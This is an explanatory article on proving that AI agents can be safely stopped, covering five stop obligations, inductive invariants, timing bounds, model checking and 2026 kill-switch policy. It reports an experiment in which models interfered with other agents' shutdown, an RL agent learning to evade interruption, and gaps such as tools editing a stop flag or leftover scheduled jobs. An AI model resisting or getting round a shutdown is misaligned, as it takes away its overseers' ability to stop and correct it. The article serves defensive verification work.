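# Formal verification of safe interruption: can a proof made before an AI agent runs cover every state it can reach?

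## What is safe interruption, and what would a proof of it have to show?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or paying invoices, with little human involvement between actions. Safe interruption is the ability of the people responsible for an agent to stop it at any moment without leaving anything dangerous behind. In formal verification, a branch of computer science, practitioners describe a system's behaviour mathematically and prove statements about it. Testing alone cannot show that a stop will work from every situation an agent might get into, so the question is whether anyone can prove this before the agent runs.

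### The agent and its states

An agent consists of a model, which is a trained network that chooses the next action, and a harness, which is the ordinary software around it. The harness runs the model in a loop, connects it to files, accounts and tools, and carries out the calls the model requests. This division matters for stopping because a model that outputs "I have stopped" has changed nothing outside itself. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that a convincing instruction to stop is of little use while the AI can still use its tools.

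The state of such a system is everything that determines what it can do next: the agent's memory, the calls still waiting, and the relevant part of the world, such as a bank balance or the contents of a database. A step takes the system from one state to another. A run is a sequence of steps from the starting state, and a reachable state is one that some run leads to. Developers will observe only a small share of a real agent's reachable states.

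Consider a small harness whose state consists of sixteen variables:

- a mode, which is running, stopping or stopped;
- ten call slots, each of them empty, approved, sent or finished;
- five sub-agents (helpers that the main agent can start for part of a task), each alive or ended.

At the start the mode is running, every slot is empty and every sub-agent is ended. The harness follows these rules:

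1. In running mode, the model may request a tool call. The harness accepts it, and a slot goes from empty to approved.
2. In running mode, the harness may pass an approved call to the outside tool, and the slot goes to sent. Effects, meaning changes outside the agent's own memory such as a file write or a payment, begin at this step and at no other.
3. In any mode, the tool may answer, which takes the slot to finished. The harness then reads the answer and empties the slot.
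4. In running mode, the agent may start a sub-agent. In any mode, a sub-agent may end. Sub-agents place their calls through the same ten slots.
5. A stop order, which is an authorised instruction to cease acting, changes the mode from running to stopping.
6. In stopping mode, the harness cancels approved calls, and their slots go back to empty.
7. The mode changes from stopping to stopped once no slot is approved or sent and no sub-agent is alive.
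8. An authorised restart changes the mode from stopped to running.

The rules don't limit which calls the model requests, or when. The check on the mode in rule 2 is easy to leave out. Suppose a programmer checks the mode only in rule 1, reasoning that an approved call doesn't need a second check. The harness could then approve a payment the model requests, the operator could order a stop, and the harness could still send the payment, all within three steps of the starting state.

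### Proof, test and monitor

An operator who tries the stop button on that faulty harness while its slots are empty will see it work, because a test examines only the states it puts the system into. Homeland Security News Wire describes a test called the stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders an agent to stand down, then checks that the agent has stopped acting and can no longer access systems. It recommends running the drill on agents working as a team, since agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart coordinated an attack on the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. A drill is good evidence about the moments when someone ran it, but few organisations have even that evidence. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real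 time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

A pre-execution proof is a mathematical argument, finished before the system runs, that a property holds in every reachable state of a formal description of the system, including states that nobody thought to test. The proof applies only to the description, so if the real harness has a step that the description lacks, the agent can still misbehave even when the proof is correct. The proof's trusted base is everything it assumes without proving, including that the description matches the code.

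A monitor checks each action while the agent runs and blocks forbidden ones. It works on the real system and deals only with the current run. It can also fail, for instance if the harness has a second route to the tools that bypasses it, so proof is still useful. Engineers can prove that every call passes through the monitor, then rely on the monitor to check individual calls.

### Five obligations

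"The agent can always be stopped safely" is too vague to prove. Five statements that are more precise can replace it, and an agent can fail any one of them while meeting the other four.

*Access* means that no reachable state lets the agent disable the stop. The example harness seems to meet this obligation because none of the agent's own steps changes the mode. But if the harness keeps its mode in a file and one of the agent's tools can edit files, the real system has a step that is missing from the eight rules.

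Access to the off switch also has to hold against interference by other agents. Financial Express reports an experiment published in September 2026 in which Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown. Across 17 models, they found interference in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, against 8.4% of control runs. An explicit instruction not to interfere made it rarer but did not eliminate it. The setting was artificial, and the result does not show that a model could defeat a well-built stop, but it suggests that designers should not count on models to leave an available off switch alone.

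*Response* means that no new effect begins later than a stated time after the order. It limits when effects begin, not when they end, because a payment that the harness has already sent may be impossible to recall. The bound in the example is zero if counted from the change of mode, but operators care about the time from when they give the order, which is however long the order takes to arrive. A bound can also come from outside the harness. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time. If an agent's credentials last ten minutes and nothing renews them, new calls that need them fail after ten minutes at most, even if the stop order never arrives.

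*Safe rest* means that the agent comes to rest in a harmless state. This is probably the hardest of the five to write down, because what counts as harmless depends on the task. Suppose an agent moves money with two calls, one that debits the first account and one that credits the second, and the stop order arrives between them. The harness cancels the second call and comes to rest with its slots quiet and its sub-agents ended, but the money has left the first account without reaching the second. None of the sixteen variables records the loss. To prove safe rest for this agent, someone has to add the accounts to the state and say which combinations of balances are acceptable.

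Safe rest can also conflict with response. Crediting the second account, or refunding the first, is a new effect, so a response bound of zero forbids it. The designer must either allow time for clean-up and specify which calls count as clean-up, or arrange the work so that no stopping point needs clean-up.

*Permanence* means that the agent stays stopped until an authorized person restarts it. But many servers run a supervisor program that restarts any program that exits. Unless an administrator has configured it otherwise, it will restart a stopped agent as if the agent had crashed.

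*Reach* means that the agent's sub-agents and outstanding jobs stop too. Rule 7 handles the sub-agents, since the harness cannot enter stopped mode while one is alive. Jobs are harder to handle. If the agent asks a cloud service to run a program every night, the service returns "accepted", and the slot goes to finished and then to empty. The nightly program still exists, but the description no longer includes it.

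Financial Express gives a similar list of requirements for a reliable kill switch: no new tasks, no access to outside tools, networks or computing resources, no restart through a connected process or another agent, clear human authority to order the shutdown, and regular independent tests. It omits safe rest. No proof about software can supply the authority to order a shutdown, because the proof assumes that somebody has the right to give the order and gives it. *The Law of Stop*, a paper by Oren Perez described in the same article, found no usable stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 AI incidents and concluded that in four out of five of those cases the missing element was legal rather than technical. If that count is roughly right, a perfect proof of all five obligations would have supplied the missing element in only about a fifth of those cases.

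### What a finite run can refute

Verification engineers distinguish safety properties from liveness properties by what would refute them. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A finite run can refute it, because nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite run can refute it, because the good thing may still happen later. To prove a safety property, it is enough to show that no sequence of steps leads to the bad event. A liveness proof must also show that the system makes progress.

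| Obligation | A finite run that refutes it | Does it need a time bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | ends in a state where a stop order no longer has any effect | no |
| Response | contains a stop order and then a new effect after the deadline | yes |
| Safe rest | ends in stopped mode with the world in a harmful condition | no, but the claim that the agent comes to rest at all does |
| Permanence | leaves stopped mode without an authorised restart | no |
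| Reach | ends in stopped mode with a sub-agent alive or a job outstanding | no, but the claim that they all end does |

A response property, which says what must follow a stop order, should set a time limit. Without one, "after a stop order, the agent eventually ceases to act" is true even of an agent that makes a thousand more payments before it stops. A single payment begun at second 31 would disprove the stronger claim that "no new effect begins more than 30 seconds after the order". Checking that claim requires a description of the system that includes a clock and guarantees that the clock advances. Otherwise, steps could go on forever while time stood still, so no deadline would ever pass and every claim about deadlines would be trivially true.

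The example harness has a fault that only a deadline exposes. Rule 7 makes the harness wait for every sent call to finish, so if an outside service never answers, the harness stays in stopping mode forever and the operator keeps waiting. The safety statements are still all true. The harness sends nothing new, so response holds, and it never enters stopped mode, so it cannot come to rest in a harmful state or with a sub-agent alive. Adding "the harness reaches stopped mode within 30 seconds" reveals the fault, and the designers then have to decide what to do with a call that is still unanswered when the time runs out.

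The same distinction applies to monitors. A monitor that can only block actions must base each decision on the finite run so far, so it can prevent a forbidden step but cannot make a hung service respond.

An agent that never does anything would satisfy all five obligations, so a proof of safe interruption has to concern a harness that still lets the agent work.

### A different meaning in reinforcement learning

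Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, already use "safely interruptible" in a different sense. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 definition concerns what an agent learns from interruptions, particularly whether it learns to avoid or seek them. For example, a delivery robot might earn a reward for each parcel and have a supervisor who halts it whenever it tries to cross a busy road. Because halted trips earn less, the robot may learn to stay off the road, as the supervisor wanted, or to cross where the supervisor cannot see it.

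That is a question about learned behaviour, while the five obligations are about what the whole system can do, so answering one doesn't answer the other. An agent could be indifferent to interruption but have a stop button that isn't connected to anything, or it could have learned to evade interruption but run inside a harness that stops it from every reachable state. Learned behaviour does affect how much a gap in access matters, because an agent that has learned to avoid interruptions is more likely to use the gap.

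### The demand for verified shutdown

Interest in checking whether AI agents can be safely interrupted grew quickly in 2026. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and the eighth is interruptibility. The report lists it under operation and monitoring, with runtime assurance and human oversight, rather than under the earlier stages of design or testing. Bengio and colleagues caution that the practices and evidence behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity.

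Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would require them to maintain the technical capability to stop inference (running the model to produce outputs), end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

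The U.S. Congress bill covers the five obligations unevenly. In the example harness, stopping inference would prevent new requests but would not stop calls already approved and waiting to go out. To stop those, a company would need the broader power to shut the system down, which the bill does not define. The bill sets no deadline in seconds or minutes. A company under an emergency order must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has complied, and the government then verifies compliance by audit, telemetry or inspection. The bill addresses access mainly after it has failed, by classing interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as a "covered incident" that the company must report within 15 days of learning of it. It partly addresses safe rest by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup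 system. It sets no conditions for a restart and has no specific provision for sub-agents or outstanding jobs.

ITPro lists two later federal proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. On 16 September, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name.

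Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to submit recommendations on the feasibility and likely efficacy of several changes to the law. One change would require a "kill switch" on frontier models (the most capable ones) and have an independent organisation continually verify its efficacy. CBS News, in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, noted that the order did not itself require any company to build one, and that in 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required certain developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

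In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California recommended on 18 November that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can carry out such a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the state would rescind its order once the imminent danger had passed, so the order would not be permanent.

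The Arabic-language outlet Khaberni reports, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, that companies would work with cloud providers on protocols for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to systems. Independent bodies would test periodically that models cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. According to Khaberni, California's report also acknowledges that models already deployed on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

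None of these proposals calls for a mathematical proof. In the California plan, "verified" means that an independent organisation has examined and tested the mechanism. But Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes the requirement as kill switches that companies' own AIs cannot compromise, which is a claim about every state the system can reach. An auditor can refute that claim with one successful attack but cannot establish it with any number of failed ones, because the mechanism might still fail in an untested state. If regulators mean "cannot" literally, they need an argument that covers the untested states as well.

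At the start of December 2026, the California plan was still a set of recommendations. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported on 2 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the plan, and that Newsom planned a further order so that agencies could begin preparing before any bill passed. A new Legislature would take office on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had said in November that he wanted "real shutdown authority" in the law. Wiblin judged that Congress did not yet have the votes to override a presidential veto of similar rules.

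## How can a finite proof cover every reachable state?

An agent can run for any number of steps, so nobody can list all its possible runs. A proof checks single steps instead, usually with an inductive invariant, which is a property that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves.

Suppose a counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each step, and must never reach 7. The counter has infinitely many reachable states, but we can prove that 7 isn't one of them by using the property "the value is even" and making three checks. Zero is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd.

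Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, give the same three conditions for programs. Write *Init* for "this is a starting state", *Step* for "the system can go from this state to that one", *Bad* for the outcome to exclude, and *Inv* for the invariant, with a prime for its value after the step:

- *Init* ⇒ *Inv* (the invariant is true initially)
- *Inv* ∧ *Step* ⇒ *Inv*′ (each step preserves it)
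- *Inv* ⇒ ¬*Bad* (it is incompatible with the bad outcome)

Each condition concerns one state or one step, so an engineer can check it against the rules of the system without following any run. To see why that is enough, suppose some run did reach a bad state. The run would start inside the invariant and end outside it, so at least one step would have to lead from inside to outside. The second condition rules out every such step. This argument holds for runs of any length.

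The invariant must include every reachable state, but it may also include many unreachable ones, so nobody has to know exactly which states are reachable. This makes the method practical. It also causes most of the work, because the second condition must hold even in the unreachable states that the invariant includes.

### A draft of the harness that fails

The claim to prove about the example harness is that when the mode is stopped, no call is sent and no sub-agent is alive. ("Sent" is the slot value from rule 2.)

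Suppose an early draft of the harness differs from the eight rules in three ways. It sends approved calls in any mode, starts sub-agents in any mode, and, under its version of rule 7, enters stopped mode as soon as no call is sent and no sub-agent is alive, even if approved calls remain.

The claim is true at the start, because the mode is running. The induction step fails, though. In a state where the mode is stopped and slot 1 is approved, the claim is true. The harness can then send the call, and the claim is false. This run leads to that failure from the starting state:

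1. The model requests a payment and the harness accepts it, so slot 1 is approved.
2. The operator orders a stop, and the mode changes to stopping.
3. No call is sent and no sub-agent is alive, so the mode changes to stopped.
4. The harness sends the payment.

Rule 6 would have cancelled the payment, but nothing makes the harness apply it before rule 7. The draft also fails in an even shorter sequence, in which the operator orders a stop, the harness enters stopped mode, and the agent starts a sub-agent.

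Real harnesses have such faults. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) compares two ways of checking for a stop. If the harness checks only once per round of model request and tool runs, a tool can start after the stop. Checking before every tool start removes this race condition. Joshi's own harness passed the tests that no tool starts after an accepted stop, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. A failed induction step is more useful than an intermittent test failure because it identifies the step responsible.

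Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found violations of a similar claim in all six open-source agent frameworks he tested, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. For at least some kinds of tool, a call already in progress took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the example's terms, the mode was stopped while a slot was still sent, so the frameworks lacked the check in rule 7.

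### The repaired design, step by step

The repair is to require running mode at the moment the harness sends a call and at the moment the agent starts a sub-agent. Even with the draft's version of rule 7, these two checks make the claim inductive:

| Step | Why the claim is true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rule 1: accept a call | The step requires running mode and leaves the mode unchanged, and the claim restricts only stopped mode |
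| Rule 2: send a call | The same, now that sending requires running mode |
| Rule 3: a tool answers, or the harness empties a finished slot | Neither step sends a call or starts a sub-agent |
| Rule 4: start a sub-agent | The step requires running mode and leaves the mode unchanged |
| Rule 4: a sub-agent ends | The number of live sub-agents falls |
| Rule 5: stop order | The new mode is stopping |
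| Rule 6: cancel an approved call | The mode remains stopping |
| Rule 7: enter stopped mode | The step requires that no call is sent and no sub-agent is alive |
| Rule 8: authorised restart | The new mode is running |

That is the whole induction step. Together with the starting state, it proves the claim for every run of the repaired design.

The repaired draft still has a fault that the claim doesn't cover. A payment can remain approved after the stop, and the harness can send it when somebody restarts the agent, perhaps days later. Joshi lists a similar case, in which a crash marker remains after a deliberate stop and a restart continues the work the person had stopped. Rule 7 as originally written prevents this in the example because it also waits until no slot is approved. With that rule restored, a stronger claim is inductive: in stopped mode, no slot is approved or sent and no sub-agent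 is alive. The only new case is rule 1, which alone creates approved calls and requires running mode.

The table also depends on the phrase "at the moment" in rule 2, which treats checking the mode and sending the call as a single step. Real code might read the mode, find it running, and send the call a millisecond later. If a stop order arrives in between, the harness can cancel the call and enter stopped mode, but the code has already passed its check and can still send the call. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes the stop order wait until both the check and the send are complete. Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each outside effect before it happens. It uses a lock to process one decision at a time.

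### When a failed induction step is not a bug

The failed step in the draft corresponded to a run from the start, but not every failed step does. The programmer in the earlier example left the mode check out of rule 2 but wrote the other seven rules correctly. The original claim about stopped mode is true of this harness in every reachable state, because the harness cannot enter stopped mode with an approved call or approve one while stopped, so it has no approved call to send.

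The induction step still fails. If the mode is stopped and slot 1 is approved, the claim is true, but rule 2 allows the harness to send the call, which makes the claim false. Verification engineers call the state before such a step a counterexample to induction. This state is unreachable, but the claim alone doesn't exclude it. Similarly, the counter claim "The value is not 7" is always true but isn't inductive, because it holds at the unreachable value 5 and the next value after 5 is 7.

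The invariant can be strengthened by adding a condition that excludes the unreachable states. For this harness the condition is "in stopped mode no slot is approved". It passes the induction step by itself, because rule 1 requires running mode and rule 7 cannot apply until all approved slots have cleared. Given this condition, rule 2 cannot send a call in stopped mode, so the original claim also passes the induction step. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) proves that it is sound in general to establish one invariant, assume it while proving another, and combine the two into a single inductive invariant.

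The strengthened proof doesn't make the programmer's harness safe to use, because the claim concerns only stopped mode and the harness can still send a payment in stopping mode.

A verification tool that reports a failed step typically shows only the states before and after it. The engineer then has to find out whether any run reaches the first state. If one does, the rules need changing. Otherwise, the invariant needs strengthening. Mistaking a reachable state for an unreachable one is fairly safe, because the strengthened invariant would exclude a state that some run reaches, so it could not pass all its checks.

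*CIll* (2026), which presents a method for generating invariants with language models, points out that if a claim is true in every reachable state, then every counterexample to its induction step must be unreachable, so the proof may exclude it. The programmer's harness has 58,025 such counterexamples (3¹⁰ − 2¹⁰, since each of the ten slots may be empty, approved or finished, and at least one must be approved). Excluding them one at a time would be slow, but the added condition excludes them all at once.

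Another option is k-induction, which assumes that the claim held in the last k states rather than only the last one. It works here only if k is at least 11. A run of unreachable states can start with one approved slot and nine finished ones, and the harness can empty the nine one by one before it sends the approved call. The claim then holds for ten states in a row before it fails. With ten thousand slots, k would have to be at least 10,001, but the added condition would stay the same.

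Finding the right condition is often the hard part. *Safety Verification of Declarative Smart Contracts* (2022) gives an example of a contract whose safety property is true but can't be proved by induction until the proof also includes "if any proposal has won, the contract has recorded that there is a winner". The tool it describes finds such conditions by generating candidates and checking them. For the example harness, the condition is easy to find because rule 7 already contains it.

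Both situations arose in Khan's verification of SoundGate. Model checking, an automatic search of the states, found that a late rejection could mark an effect as rejected after the gate had already released it. A deductive proof tool independently flagged the same step. This was a real bug, and Khan changed the gate to refuse late decisions about released effects. To prove the induction step for closing a run, Khan also needed a strengthening condition that the gate keeps no separate records of a run's effects once the run is closed.

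### How long the stop takes

The claim about stopped mode would be true even if the harness never entered that mode. Proving that the harness reaches it, and by when, requires a measure that decreases. *Checking Qualitative Liveness Properties of Replicated Systems with Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) defines a ranking function, which assigns each state a non-negative whole number. The number falls on certain chosen steps and never rises on any other, so the chosen steps can happen at most as many times as the number's starting value.

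For the example harness under the original eight rules, let *N* be the number of sent calls plus the number of live sub-agents, which is at most 10 + 5 = 15. Only sending a call or starting a sub-agent raises *N*, and both require running mode, so *N* cannot rise once stopping begins. It falls by one whenever a call finishes or a sub-agent ends, so at most fifteen such steps remain. The number of approved calls also cannot rise, because rule 1 adds none in stopping mode and rule 6 removes them. When both numbers reach zero, rule 7 applies.

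Fifteen steps could still take forever if a tool call never returned. Rule 3 therefore needs a timeout, so that the harness stops waiting for any call after 30 seconds and marks the slot finished.

If the calls run in parallel, each call's 30 seconds begin when the harness sends it. Any call still in the sent state during stopping was sent before stopping began, so it times out no later than 30 seconds after the stop, however many calls there are. The bound can also be written as an invariant. Let *c* be the seconds since stopping began and *a* the age of any call still in the sent state. Then *a* ≥ *c*, because the call was sent before stopping began and both numbers grow at the same rate. The timeout guarantees *a* ≤ 30, so *c* ≤ 30 while any call is still in the sent state.

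The proof needs a separate assumption about sub-agents, since a sub-agent may be generating text or stuck in a loop with no call outstanding. Suppose the harness ends each sub-agent within 5 seconds of the stop or of its last call finishing, whichever is later. All calls have finished by 30 seconds, so all sub-agents have ended by 35.

Now suppose the tool handles one call at a time, and each call's 30-second timeout starts only when the tool begins that call. The first call finishes within 30 seconds of the stop, the second within 60 and the tenth within 300. If the sub-agents then end one after another, each taking up to 5 seconds, the last one ends within 325 seconds of the stop. In general, with *n* slots, *m* sub-agents, a timeout of *T* and an ending time of *d*, the bound is *T* + *d* when the calls run in parallel and the sub-agents end in parallel, and *nT* + *md* when both happen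 in sequence.

The queue creates a worse problem than the longer wait. The last call may not begin its work until 270 seconds after the stop, but rule 2 assumes that effects begin when the harness sends the call. That assumption is false for this tool, and so is the response bound of zero. The harness can fix both problems by holding waiting calls in its own slots as approved and sending one only when the tool is free. At most one call has then been sent when the stop arrives, rule 6 cancels the others, and the bound for calls is 30 seconds again.

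These figures rest on several assumptions besides the one about sub-agents:

- Time advances, and the harness carries out each timeout, cancellation and change of mode as soon as it is due. Any delay adds to the bound.
- Sub-agents place calls only through the ten slots, and nothing retries a call or extends its timeout after the stop.
- The count starts at the change of mode, so the time the stop order takes to arrive comes on top.
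- When a call times out, the tool has really stopped working on it.

The last assumption is the weakest. When a call times out, the harness changes its slot from sent to finished, which makes the claim "no call is sent" true even if the tool is still running. Khan found that in three of the six frameworks, a call could take effect after the caller had received the timeout. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported an abort, but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect in all three trials. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a protocol in which missing evidence gives the result "indeterminate" and a timeout never counts as success. In the example, this would add a fifth slot value, "unknown". The harness could still reach stopped mode on time, but the operator would know that a payment might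 yet go through.

Clean-up calls also complicate the count, because *N* can go up again if the harness may refund a half-finished transfer after the stop. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, address a similar problem in workflows where a failure can send work back to an earlier step and restore the attempts that step had used. If each step has its own allowance of such repairs, two steps can send work back to each other forever. With a single allowance of *R* repairs for the whole workflow, the total number of attempts is at most *R* + 1 times the number without repairs.

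Their proof tracks two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left, and lets the attempts left rise as long as the repairs left fall. The same method works for the harness, using the number of clean-up calls left and *N*. If the other calls run in parallel and the harness may then make up to *K* clean-up calls, one after another, all the calls finish within 30(*K* + 1) seconds. A single clean-up call, such as a refund, therefore raises the limit from 30 seconds to 60, not counting the time for sub-agents.

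### Ten slots or ten thousand

Each row in the table of steps is about an arbitrary slot or sub-agent, so the same proof covers ten slots or ten thousand. An exhaustive search, by contrast, has to visit more states with each added slot. For SoundGate, the search covered 729 states with two runs and two effects per run, and 74,805,201 with four runs and three effects per run. The inductive proof consisted of 68 machine-checked obligations and covers any number of runs and effects.

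Induction can also cover any number of sub-agents, including those started by other sub-agents. *DelegateGuard* (2026) considers a queued worker that wakes after the task that created it has been cancelled. Its monitor allows an action only if the worker's permission and every permission it derives from are still active. This guarantee follows by induction on the recorded sequence of events, however long the chain of delegation. Moon and Varshney applied the method to actual agent software in *Containment Verification* (2026), with machine-checked proofs for a small agent framework.

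The time bound doesn't always scale as well as the proof. Ten thousand calls running in parallel still finish within 30 seconds of the stop, but in the design where the tool processes calls from a queue, the bound is 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days.

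## How quickly do the states multiply when an agent has tools?

The inductive proof for the example harness required checking only single steps, but somebody had to find the right invariant. Model checking needs no invariant. A program begins at the starting state, generates every state the rules allow, and checks the property in each one. ("Model" here means the formal description of the system, not the trained network inside an agent.) The search is automatic, but it can prove the property only if the computer can check all the states, and every tool call, file and sub-agent multiplies their number.

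### How the search works

The program keeps a list of the states it has found and a queue of those it still has to explore. It takes a state from the queue, applies every rule that fits, and checks each resulting state. It adds new states to both the list and the queue and discards the rest. When the queue is empty, the program has found every reachable state. The search ends even though the harness can run forever, because an endless run only revisits states on the list.

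If a state violates the property, the program can list the steps that led there. In the faulty draft of the harness, the shortest such run is the three-step one that ends with a new sub-agent. A search that starts with the states closest to the start finds it almost at once, because only 148 states lie within two steps. The run begins at the starting state, so the engineer doesn't have to check whether the failure can really happen, as they would after a failed induction step. *AgentRFC* (2026), which tests agent protocols with the model checker TLC, runs a separate search for each of 11 invariants, because a single search would stop at the first violation. It then replays each failing run against real software.

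### From a hundred million states to a hundred trillion

The example harness has three modes, ten slots with four possible values each, and five sub-agents with two possible values each, which gives 3 × 4¹⁰ × 2⁵ = 100,663,296 combinations. About a third of them are unreachable, because in stopped mode each slot is empty or finished and no sub-agent is alive, which leaves only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states in that mode. Every combination of slots and sub-agents can occur in running and stopping mode, so the reachable total is 67,109,888.

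A computer can search that many states. Khan's search of 75 million states on SoundGate took about 29 minutes on 16 threads, or roughly 43,000 states per second. At that rate, searching the example would take 26 minutes. With twenty slots instead of ten, there would be about 1.06 × 10¹⁴ combinations, two-thirds of them reachable, and the search would take about 52 years.

This exponential growth is called state-space explosion, and it appears in Khan's counts. With three effects per run, three runs gave 804,357 states and four runs gave exactly 93 times as many. A fifth run would bring the total to almost 7 billion and the time to about 45 hours.

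Large searches are also slightly less certain, because TLC saves memory by storing a short numerical fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC skips one of them. It estimated the probability of such a collision in Khan's largest search at 0.18%.

A language model's context, the text it reads before choosing its next action, has far more possible values. If it holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has 100,000²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, and no search will ever cover them all. One more token multiplies that number by 100,000, which is more than eight extra slots would do. The example harness avoids this problem because its rules let the model request any call at any time. What the harness can do then doesn't depend on what the model has read, so the state can leave out the context.

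### Where the states come from

Concurrent calls add far fewer states than the number of orders they can happen in. If the harness sends ten approved calls and the tool answers them, the twenty steps can happen in about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ different orders. But they pass through only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, because a state depends on whether each call is waiting, sent or answered, not on the order of the steps. A tester has to try the orders one by one, and may not be able to tell which of two nearly simultaneous events came first. One of the stop tests that Joshi describes counts anything arriving in the same millisecond as the stop as arriving after it, whereas a model checker explores both orders.

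The order in which tool answers arrive multiplies the states once something records it, such as a log or the model's context. After ten answers, a harness that logs their order has 3,628,800 possible final states, compared with one for a harness without a log.

Modeling the agent in smaller steps also adds states. Describing the gap between checking the mode and sending a call takes a fifth slot value, "checked", which raises the count from 100 million to 937.5 million. Joshi's harness also has open approval requests and waits before retries, and adding a slot value for each would bring the count to 27 billion. It would be unwise to leave them out, since that harness incorrectly treats a stop during a retry wait as a failure.

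Memory and files add even more states, because every bit that can affect a later step doubles the count. A one-kilobyte file has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible contents. A usable description has to keep only what matters about the file, such as whether a settings file contains "running" or "stopped".

Two copies of the harness running side by side have about 10¹⁶ joint states, the square of the count for one copy. Recording which agent placed each call also multiplies the states within a single harness. If the main agent and five sub-agents can all place calls, each slot has 19 possible values instead of four, and the total reaches 5.9 × 10¹⁴. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that checking several agents together is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory,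 but every known general method for solving them can take exponential time.

Agents also leave a long gap between reading and acting. In a constructed example from Khan (2026), *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books the old one. Similarly, an agent that has read "running" from a shared record could still act after a stop. The state must therefore include what each agent last read as well as the current value. Khan's search covered only two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations.

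Randomness mostly adds steps between states rather than new states. When a model samples its output, one state can lead to several others, and a search for forbidden states follows every possible step, however unlikely. Calculating the probability of a failure is harder because each step then needs a probability.

The state includes hidden parts of the world. After a call times out, for example, the tool may or may not still be working on it, and the search has to cover both cases. The growth is far worse if the question is whether an operator who sees only part of the state can always bring the system to rest. The search must then track every set of states the operator might think possible, and 100,663,296 states have 2^100,663,296 subsets. Dantas and colleagues point out that when several agents remember everything but cannot see one another's state, the general question of what a group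 of them can bring about is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it in every case.

A shell or code interpreter makes the state effectively unbounded. The agent can write a program, start it in the background, fill a disk with its output and connect to other machines, and the state includes whatever the program might compute. Most of this state may not matter for stopping, though. Joshi lists the option of killing the tool's whole process group, meaning the program and any programs it has started. A description could then reduce the group to two values, alive or killed, but it would be wrong about any program that has left the group or runs on another machine.

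### Ways to shrink the search

Symmetry reduction is the most effective remedy for the example. The slots all follow the same rules, so it doesn't matter whether slot 3 or slot 7 holds the sent call. The search only has to track how many slots have each value and how many sub-agents are live. Ten slots can divide among four values in 286 ways (13 choose 3), and the number of live sub-agents runs from zero to five, so the number of states falls from the original hundred million to 3 × 286 × 6 = 5,148.

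| Slots | All combinations | After symmetry reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98,304 | 1,008 |
| 10 | 100,663,296 | 5,148 |
| 20 | 1.06 × 10¹⁴ | 31,878 |
| 40 | 1.16 × 10²⁶ | 222,138 |

Symmetry disappears as the parts become different. If the designer reserves one of the ten slots for clean-up calls, the count goes from 5,148 to 15,840. If every call has its own amount, recipient and deadline, hardly any two slots are interchangeable. Symmetry alone may also not be enough. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a protocol for verifying claims in networks of agents, combines symmetry reduction with very small models and covers 38,563 states in three searches. A larger run with three claims, two agents and two verifiers passed 166 million states before it ran out of computing power.

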